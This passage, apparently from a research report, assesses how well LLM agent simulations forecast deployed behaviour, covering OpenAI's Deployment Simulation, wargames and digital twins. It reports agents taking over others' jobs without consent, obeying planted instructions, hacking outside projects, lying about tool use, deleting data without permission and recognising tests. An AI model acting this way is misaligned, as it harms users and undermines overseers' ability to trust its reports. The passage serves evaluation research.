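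The designers wrote scarcity into the scenarios, so some conflict was certain. They read the transcripts to find out how the agents responded. In the computing environment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the takeovers for good teamwork. In the clinic, teams on Opus 5 did better when their agents could not message one another, with a success rate of 81%, compared with 70% when they could. In the fourth environment, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. A Claude model judged whether users had consented and whether claims were unfounded, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

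Some of these failures depend on the harness. In the group orders, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but it appeared in that agent's input in only 47% to 67%, because the harness allowed an agent to order before reading its messages. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read them, 73% of previously failed runs on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the same scenarios without the change. This is good evidence that ordering before reading messages caused some of the failures, but a real ordering service will have the same problem only if its software handles messages in a similar way. Designers can build a result into a simulation without noticing, so they should check the harness before reporting a surprising failure as a discovery.

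### What officials noticed in a wrong simulation

The people who run an institution can often spot such mistakes faster than the programmers. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado spent 16 months building simulations with five university officials responsible for emergencies and crisis communication. Their first version had 100 simulated students react online to a lockdown announcement. The officials cared about rumours but couldn't compare the simulated ones with real conversations, many of which are in private channels. They and the researchers switched to simulating an evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which takes place in public every year.

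The next version had 500 agents, and the officials immediately asked about wheelchair ramps, aisles and volunteers. A later version added these and had 3,000 agents. In it, the officials saw crowds collide well before reaching the exits, and they used recordings to train volunteers. All the simulated spectators were still students, and one official pointed out that every graduate brings a family. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half the crowd were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as graduates went to find them. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families.

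The simulation left families out, so it did not reveal the family problem. The officials knew about families but had not mentioned them in the early interviews. They did so only after watching the simulated crowd behave unrealistically. A simulation can therefore help people pool what they know even when its results are wrong, provided they feel free to criticise it.

Once the simulated crowd took about as long to leave as the real one, roughly 20 minutes, the officials were willing to simulate emergencies. They had expected moving the volunteers to speed up an evacuation, but it made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. It isn't clear how much the language models contributed to this result, because a conventional program moved the agents around the stadium and the researchers didn't compare the simulation with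 an ordinary evacuation model.

The officials discussed the results but did not treat the evacuation times as forecasts. They sent the new exit to a feasibility review and adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different emergencies. Li and colleagues did not test whether these changes make a real evacuation safer.

### Can a language model surprise its designers?

Schelling argued for games on the grounds that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he accepted that the other attractions of games, such as motivation and the freedom to mock official policy, do not show that games can produce insights that ordinary analysis cannot. The case for games as a source of new insight therefore depends on the other players, who may think of things that one player would not. This is a problem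 for simulations, because a language model learns from text that people have already written, and if all the agents run on one model, the designer has in a sense only one other player.

One answer is that Schelling's limit applies to a particular person or team, and a language model has learned from far more text than any design team could read. One specialist who reviewed the lists in the study by Fröhling and colleagues said, "There were a few risks that I never thought about in this way". But environmental effects were almost entirely absent from the answers of all three models tested, although the specialists saw that discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Running the same models again would probably not have filled this gap, because the number of distinct risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs.

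CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that human designers drift towards worst-case scenarios, and suggests using language models to write many alternative starting points cheaply. One of its three authors works for the AI company Scale AI. The proposal is weakened because language models can drift in the same direction. Before Fröhling and colleagues gave their simulated participants different attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks.

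A group can produce a result that none of its members proposed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment where groups of nine agents chose which resource to request, and the researchers counted how many of eight jobs each group completed. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same prompts, so only the grouping differed. With a model called Sol, agents requested resource A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet groups with mixed numbers completed an average of 7.25 jobs, compared with 5.12 for groups with a common number. Studying the agents' answers individually, without knowing the groups, could not have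 revealed this difference.

Designers can fail to anticipate such effects. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent receives a different snippet of a flag. Its designers, Pavlova and Tanaka, expected accuracy to rise with the number of agents and then level off. Accuracy peaked at about 16 agents and then fell.

Schelling required that neither side in a game know the other's plans. Copies of one model can meet this condition, but they are likely to overlook the same things. Their interactions are therefore better at revealing unexpected results of ordinary actions than at producing actions the model would never think of. This limitation matters little when the simulated agents represent deployed copies of the same model, which will have the same blind spots, but it matters a great deal when they stand in for people, such as a fraudster who relies entirely on a trick nobody has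 written down.

### Why many clean runs prove little

One sound simulation run can show that a failure is possible, but showing that it is impossible would require ruling it out in every possible run, under every condition the deployment might meet.

Clean runs cannot rule out a failure, partly because a rare failure may be absent by chance. If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the probability that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Agents on Opus 5 never took over another user's job in the shared computing environment. At the study's standard of 20 runs for each of the 22 scenarios with usable data, that is 440 clean runs. A takeover that happens in 0.7% of runs would have about a 5% chance of never appearing, because 0.993⁴⁴⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, an organisation that shared its computers this way every night could expect two or three takeovers a year.

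More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they cannot reveal what the simulation leaves out. The evacuation model with only students would never have shown a graduate pushing back through the crowd to find a parent, however many times it ran.

A veteran of Cold War crisis games described a similar result to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. The veteran had expected it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game was meant to study what would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, but after "many, many games", nothing much had ever happened there. This was a reason to doubt that escalation came easily, but it could not show that escalation was impossible, since the players had faced only the crises that the organisers invented.

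### The agency looks for failures

The benefits agency already suspects that wrongful refusals can spread through case notes, so finding this in the simulation would only confirm its suspicion. To find other failures, it needs people to read the logs without a fixed list of questions, preferably people who did not design the simulation. It should also show its caseworkers a rough early version of the simulation and ask them what is missing. They may mention that applicants often send documents in several batches, or that a neighbour sometimes phones on an applicant's behalf.

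Suppose the designers add the batches, and a reader then notices that some claims never receive a decision. Each time a document arrives, an agent thanks the applicant and asks for the next one. No agent has refused anything, so the count of wrongful refusals is zero, but the applicant has no money. The clinic had a similar failure. When patients' information arrived in pieces, agents on Sonnet 5 failed to book some patients in time, and they offered 78% of those patients an alternative to an appointment, such as a place on a waiting list.

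The agency should first look for the cause in the simulation software. A simulated agent might go idle after each reply with nothing to prompt it again, while the real case system would send a reminder after two weeks. In that case, the stalled claims are an artifact of the simulation, and the designers should add the reminder and repeat the runs. If claims still stall, the agency can make one agent responsible for seeing that every claim gets a decision. If the stalled claims then largely disappear over repeated runs, diffusion of responsibility becomes a plausible explanation, and the agency can try the same remedy in a pilot.

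The agency also has to word the finding carefully. Levine, Schelling's opponent at RAND, warned in a passage quoted by A Horse of Peas (2007) that readers may well mistake a game's result for settled policy advice if the wording allows it. The agency's report could state that agents can leave a claim undecided when documents arrive in batches, and that nobody yet knows how often this would happen with real applicants. If the agency had found no stalled claims, the report would need to describe the files, messages and delays in the simulation, so that a caseworker could see which conditions nobody tried.

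## Agents that play themselves

The war in a command-and-control game is imaginary, but Rubel would treat the staff work as experimental data because it is "actual—not simulated". Designers can get more of these data by keeping the war simple and playing it many times. Rubel reports that such repeated games have produced valid statistics.

The same reasoning applies to a simulated agent that runs on the model an institution will deploy. It may even apply better, because an officer always knows that no lives depend on the game, while a model must judge from its input alone whether the stakes are real.

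### Same model, same text

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the harness draws one at random according to those probabilities. The calculation depends only on the model and the text it receives. If the simulation and the deployment use the same model and give it the same text, their responses come from the same probability distribution. Any two responses may still differ, but over many runs each kind of response will appear about as often in the simulation as in the deployment.

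Giving a simulated agent the same text as a deployed one is difficult because the text comes from several places. The developer and the institution write the instructions and describe the tools. Users supply the inputs, the environment returns the results of tool calls, and earlier steps leave a history. A simulation has to match all of these as well as the model.

Institutions often test one model and deploy its successor. OpenAI's (2026) safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a message board where other agents have apparently posted instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra followed them in none.

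Changing an agent's instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

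The choice of inputs can change a rate by a factor of hundreds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report how often GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, produced harassment. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before, 21% of responses were unsafe. In ordinary conversations the rate was 0.063%, about 330 times lower.

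The environment and the history are harder to copy. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulated income database that never fails would not show how the benefits agency's agents behave when the real one is down. The simulation would also start with empty case notes, while an agent six months into deployment would read notes that other agents had written.

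No simulation will match its deployment exactly, so it matters how much error the mismatches cause. OpenAI has measured this error for its own products.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. It reuses real inputs instead of inventing them, in five steps:

1. Pick random points in recent conversations where a user has just sent a message. Keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
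2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and count. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

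Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 concern content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished work. Another model graded the responses, so the method forecasts what that grader will flag. The study excludes business customers and conversations with attached files, so an agency that works mainly from applicants' documents would have to repeat the study on its own cases.

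For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast better than a baseline that assumes no change from the previous model.
- It would also beat an estimate from Challenging Prompts, the OpenAI test that produced the 21% figure for harassment.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses.

### How good the forecasts were

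The simulation was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 of the content rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts got it right for 7.

This comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the baseline gave no direction. Nine of the 13 changes also belong to earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect. With smaller changes included, the simulation scored 20 of 27 and the baseline 16 of 27.

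The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts equally for rare and common behaviours.

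But a high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
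|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation failed to beat the no-change forecast. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N responses, the score is

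−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A few behaviours decided the result. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on made-up facts, and the bad forecast for disguised calculations then put it behind.

The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to developers, but they can't use this pattern to choose which forecast to trust, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

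The revisions to the registered forecasts are another reason for caution. The original forecasts, made before GPT-5.4's release, did not significantly beat either baseline. OpenAI improved the simulation after the release, but before the team had seen the results. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, and a method with no real advantage would do that well only 0.6% of the time. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected an error that had made the baseline too weak, which raised the 0.6% to 4.7%. Williams and colleagues say that the 4.7% figure should not count as confirmation.

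On the third hypothesis, an automated search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations, and the researchers assume that their search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for the search's sensitivity is a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

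### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations, after its release. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S, and the real rate A. Then

F / A = (F / S) × (S / A).

The first factor compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulation, so it measures the error from outdated inputs. The second compares the simulation with reality when the inputs are right, so it measures the error from the environment. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

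The environment caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software that generated the responses, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. Even with the real model and real conversations, a difference in the environment was enough to spoil a forecast. A benefits agency that tests its agents in a separate system from its live one should expect similar errors.

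Outdated inputs increased the error less than one might expect, but the old and new models were only months apart and were used in the same product. When the researchers instead replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying these older conversations still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is useful to outside auditors who cannot see a company's private data.

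Part of the problem is that the real rate changes even while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI also updates ChatGPT's instructions between releases. A single-number forecast will miss some of that variation, however good the simulation is.

There is little later evidence. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a median environment error of 1.5 when it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. But it could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

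### Signs of a test, and simulated tools

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a simulation may not match deployment even if every instruction is the same. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real use or a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of conventional evaluations. The model's written reasoning addressed how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in more than 60% of the runs in conventional alignment tests.

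Agents with tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call can depend on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

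To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated versions of a task and asked it to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated version half the time. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that simulated the tools four aids: the original conversation, a working copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%. The original conversation helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, because it then contains no answers to the new model's requests.

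Later results were somewhat worse. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of the difference between Astra's rate and the original traffic's may come from Astra itself, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models.

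OpenAI uses these simulations mainly to compare models. Over 54,218 replayed tasks, its monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The difference was about as large in the tasks where neither model showed any sign of suspecting a test. Such a comparison can still be valid despite errors in the simulated tools if those errors affect both models alike. In one rough check against reality, OpenAI monitored its employees' real use and saw increases in serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol that were similar in size to those in the earlier simulation.

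### What a single response leaves out

Deployment Simulation gives a model one real situation and simulates a single turn, which may include many actions if the model has tools. A grader then assesses the result, but no user or other agent reacts to it, so the method does not simulate a society. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This supports using single turns for ChatGPT, where a person writes every other message, but it is weak evidence about a team of agents that write most of one another's inputs.

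In such a team, an error in one response changes the text that other agents read. Suppose that each false case note in the benefits office leads, on average, to m further false notes by agents who read it. One original mistake then produces

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

false notes in total, provided m is below 1. If the simulation puts m at 0.4 and the true value is 0.6, the forecast is 1.7 false notes and the real number is 2.5. If the simulation puts m at 0.6 and the true value is 0.9, the forecast is 2.5 and the real number is 10. In both cases the error in m is a factor of 1.5, the same as OpenAI's median error for single responses. If m is 1 or more, the notes keep multiplying until somebody intervenes.

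Replay is also impossible at first, because an institution that has never used teams of agents has no record of their messages. OpenAI has a similar gap in its data. In internal testing it noticed Codex agents contacting other agents that worked for the same user, but it acknowledges that none of the measurements it published for Astra capture how often this happens. Its message-board test measures how agents react to messages from strangers, but the designers wrote those messages and revised them repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour.

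The agency could still use the method for part of its question. It has thousands of closed claims, with real documents and caseworkers' notes. It could stop each claim at a random point, have an agent take the next step, and ask experienced staff to check a sample of the results. That would give a reasonable estimate of how often an agent makes a mistake in its first week, when people have still written the notes it reads. Once agents write the notes, the old files no longer represent what an agent would read. The agency would then need to run a small pilot, collect the notes the agents produce, and replay from those.

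### When the designers invent the inputs

Most simulated societies have no real inputs. A well-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. All eight agents in a run used the same model, and another language model described the consequences of their actions. Conflicts escalated to some degree with all five models tested, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn against extrapolating from it to real deployments. The models they tested are now several generations old.

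In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then moved simultaneously. A move consisted of a public signal of the leader's intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. The models chose actions from a list of 30 that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The list described the actions but left out their scores, which Payne assigned on a scale that reached 1,000.

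The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached three of the levels on this scale.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most peaceful action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

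The players in this study are the commercial models themselves, but Payne wrote everything else: the states, the leaders' personalities, the crises and the rules. Some of the results come directly from that text. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice because a rule meant to represent accidents occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that emphasizes its unpredictability in that role may just be following the briefing. Payne also counts models' arguments that "this opportunity may not come again" as evidence for a theory about rising powers, but one of the quoted passages, from Claude, attributes that point to the scenario itself.

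The results with deadlines are more interesting because nobody told the models to behave differently under time pressure. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both of the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, so safety tests should vary the time frame. The results support that possibility for GPT-5.2, but they are weaker evidence that deadlines caused the change because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

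None of these percentages is a forecast. The most striking one is in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Signalling includes alerts and posturing as well as threats, and every scenario was a confrontation between nuclear powers, so the figure describes how these models respond to simulated confrontations of that kind. Payne's models also held supreme command, whereas governments are exploring AI as an aid to analysts and decision-makers.

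A defence ministry that wanted to estimate how often an AI adviser would recommend something reckless would need real inputs, as OpenAI had. It could replay the routine reports that its analysts handle and count the reckless recommendations. This would test the adviser on routine work, but there is no archive of nuclear crises large enough to test it on those, where its advice would matter most.

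## Language models standing in for people

The AI agents in the benefits agency's simulation play themselves, but language models may also play the applicants and human caseworkers. Any forecast then depends on player realism, which is how closely the players in a game behave like the people they represent. Green's students showed that players do not always need the real person's experience, but those students had ordinary human reactions, and a language model may react differently.

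### Four standards of realism

Researchers who call a stand-in realistic may have any of four standards in mind.

| Standard | What the benefits agency would check |
|---|---|
| Sounding like a person | Whether staff can tell a simulated applicant's letter from a real one |
| Matching average answers | Whether 40% of the refused stand-ins appeal, if 40% of refused applicants do |
| Matching the spread of answers | Whether the right numbers give up at once, appeal once or keep fighting for a year |
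| Responding to a change as people would | Whether the stand-ins' appeal rate moves as the real one does when AI agents start deciding claims |

Only the last standard supports a forecast about a new arrangement. Suppose that 40% of refused applicants appeal today, and that the rate would fall to 25% if they knew a machine had decided, because they would see no point in arguing with it. Stand-ins that appeal 40% of the time in both cases match today's rate, which the agency could find in its own records, but miss the 15-point drop that the deployment would cause.

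The last standard is also the hardest to check, because it requires observations of real people both before and after a change. The other standards are still useful, because a claim about a rate needs the right starting level as well as the right change, and the rare applicants who cause an institution the most trouble show up only if the spread is right.

### Experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

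*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a crisis game. The conference version, published in October 2024, covers 107 experts. The figures below come from an expanded version with 214 experts in 48 teams.

Each team advised the US president on a stand-off near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, the team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the teams learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The organisers also randomly assigned whether China then escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. Over the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions.

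GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game. In each game, one model wrote the entire discussion of a six-person team and then gave the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each configuration.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts' rates. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. But GPT-3.5 matched the experts least well in its reactions to the conditions that the organisers varied at random. The experts reacted to China's behaviour but showed no significant reaction to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also reacted to the training. This evidence is thin, because a small human reaction could easily go undetected with only 48 teams, and the comparison covers only whether each effect was significant, not how large it was.

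The models were also poor at representing different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions emphasised disagreement, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". A planner could not have used these games to learn how a hawkish cabinet would differ from a cautious one.

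All three models are now several generations old. The design may also have limited their performance, because one model wrote every part. A separate agent for each adviser might do better, as separate role-players did in Green and Armstrong's experiments, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test this.

### Copies of particular people

Newer studies give the model far more information about the person it represents. The most thorough is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers then gave the model part of each person's record and asked it to answer as that person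 would. They have since repeated their tests with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different methods matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

| Method | Matching answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3 |
| Stand-in that knows the person's demographics | 60.4 |
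| Stand-in that has read the interview | 69.4 |
| Stand-in that has read the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 |

Researchers often divide a stand-in's accuracy by the person's own consistency, since nobody can expect a copy to be more like the person than the person is. By that measure the best stand-in scores 72.8 / 79.5 = 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% by the same measure, without any knowledge of the individual. A stricter measure starts from that simple guess and asks how much of the remaining distance the stand-in covers:

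(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%.

The stand-in given only a person's age, sex, race and politics covers 5%, so it captures little of what is individual about that person. The interviews therefore made a real difference.

The same caution applies to other studies of "digital twins", or stand-ins for particular people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a score of 88% relative to people's own consistency for twins of 2,058 Americans. The twins' plain accuracy was about 72%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer someone's personality from their writing, and found that many low average errors came from answers close to what people in general would give.

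Simple baselines are also hard to beat by much when predicting whole populations. A specialised model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted the distribution of answers to new survey questions within groups. On average, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when the national figure was used for every group.

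Simulated people can match the average of real people but vary less. In one of the studies reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people scored an average of 3.579 on a scale of quantitative skill, and their digital twins scored 3.573. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, was 0.451 for the people and 0.355 for the twins. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the people score below 2.68, compared with 0.6% of the twins. An agency that used such a simulation to study its least confident applicants would find about a quarter as many of them as among its real applicants.

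Richer information reduces this problem. In the study by Park and colleagues, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread with demographics alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. But a stand-in's answer to one question still predicted its other answers too well. The average correlation between two answers was 0.12 among the real people and 0.21 among the best stand-ins. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a similar result with a Dutch survey panel. Their stand-ins came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable values, but did not reproduce how the answers related to one another.

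### How stand-ins respond to a change

The five experiments in the interview study matter more to the agency than the survey, because each compares people under two conditions. The best stand-ins ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. But their typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large, and for stand-ins given only demographics it was 8.2 times. The correlation is unaffected by this error, because multiplying every forecast by five would leave it unchanged. It is also imprecise because there were only five experiments, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.99 by the standard approximation.

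In one of the five studies, people showed no significant effect. Stand-ins built from demographics showed a significant effect, and those built from survey answers showed one in the opposite direction. Only the stand-ins given the interviews matched the people in showing no significant effect.

Park and colleagues warn that exaggerated effects also lead to pilots that are too small. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an estimate that is 4.9 times too large makes the planned pilot about 24 times too small.

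The best evidence in favour of language models is still the test by Hewitt and others on 70 experiments. GPT-4 scored 91%, which means an adjusted correlation of 0.91 and explains about 83% of the variation. Anthis and colleagues add that laypeople scored 84% and that experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4. Hewitt and others did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where help would be most valuable.

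In that test, GPT-4 acted more as an expert forecaster than as a stand-in for people, because the prompt asked it to predict how they would respond. An agency that wants to know whether a new refusal letter will increase appeals could try asking a model directly before building a thousand simulated applicants.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the last standard more broadly, using 30 tests drawn from published studies of human subjects. Eleven of the tests vary one detail of a situation. One checks whether simulated people, like real people, disclose more on a website with a casual design than on one that looks professional. Across all 30 tests, twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer models were not reliably better.

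The scoring makes these numbers hard to interpret. On the eleven tests, simulated people who ignored the change would score 50. If 70% of them disclosed on the casual site and 50% on the professional one, the score would be only 54. Some configurations scored above 95, but under the published formula, a score that high requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one condition as in the other. Because stand-ins tend to exaggerate effects, a very high score is as likely to indicate exaggeration as realism.

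Choices with money at stake were even harder to predict. In the interview study, participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, stand-ins given a person's interview and survey answers missed that person's choice by an average of 0.29, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The stand-ins favoured the highest-earning choices too strongly, and including the interviews did not correct this.

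Aaru, a company that sells simulated populations, got the 2024 US election wrong, according to *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication Huxiu. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how bad the miss was. A forecast that gave the losing candidate a 53% chance would have been hardly worse than one that gave 47%. The article also reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in a day and came close to the original results, but unlike the election, that survey had already taken place.

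### Simulated customers of AI agents

The closest evidence to the agency's own situation comes from customer service, where developers commonly test AI agents on simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people. They recruited 451 people to act as customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning a purchase. An agent running on GPT-5.2 served them, then served 31 different simulated customers on the same tasks.

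The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, completing up to 77.8% of tasks. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the easiest simulated customers, so a company that relied on those customers would have missed about 39% of the failures.

The transcripts suggest this is because simulated customers make the agent's job easier. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a real one says they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Real customers also used more accusatory language. Most of the simulations didn't test whether an agent could get an order number from an irritated person.

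The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 gave it higher marks than people did for how human it seemed and for whether they would use it again. Automatic scoring, which checked only whether the company's database ended up in the expected state, could not replace human ratings either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. In some of these, the agent may have correctly refused a request that company policy did not allow.

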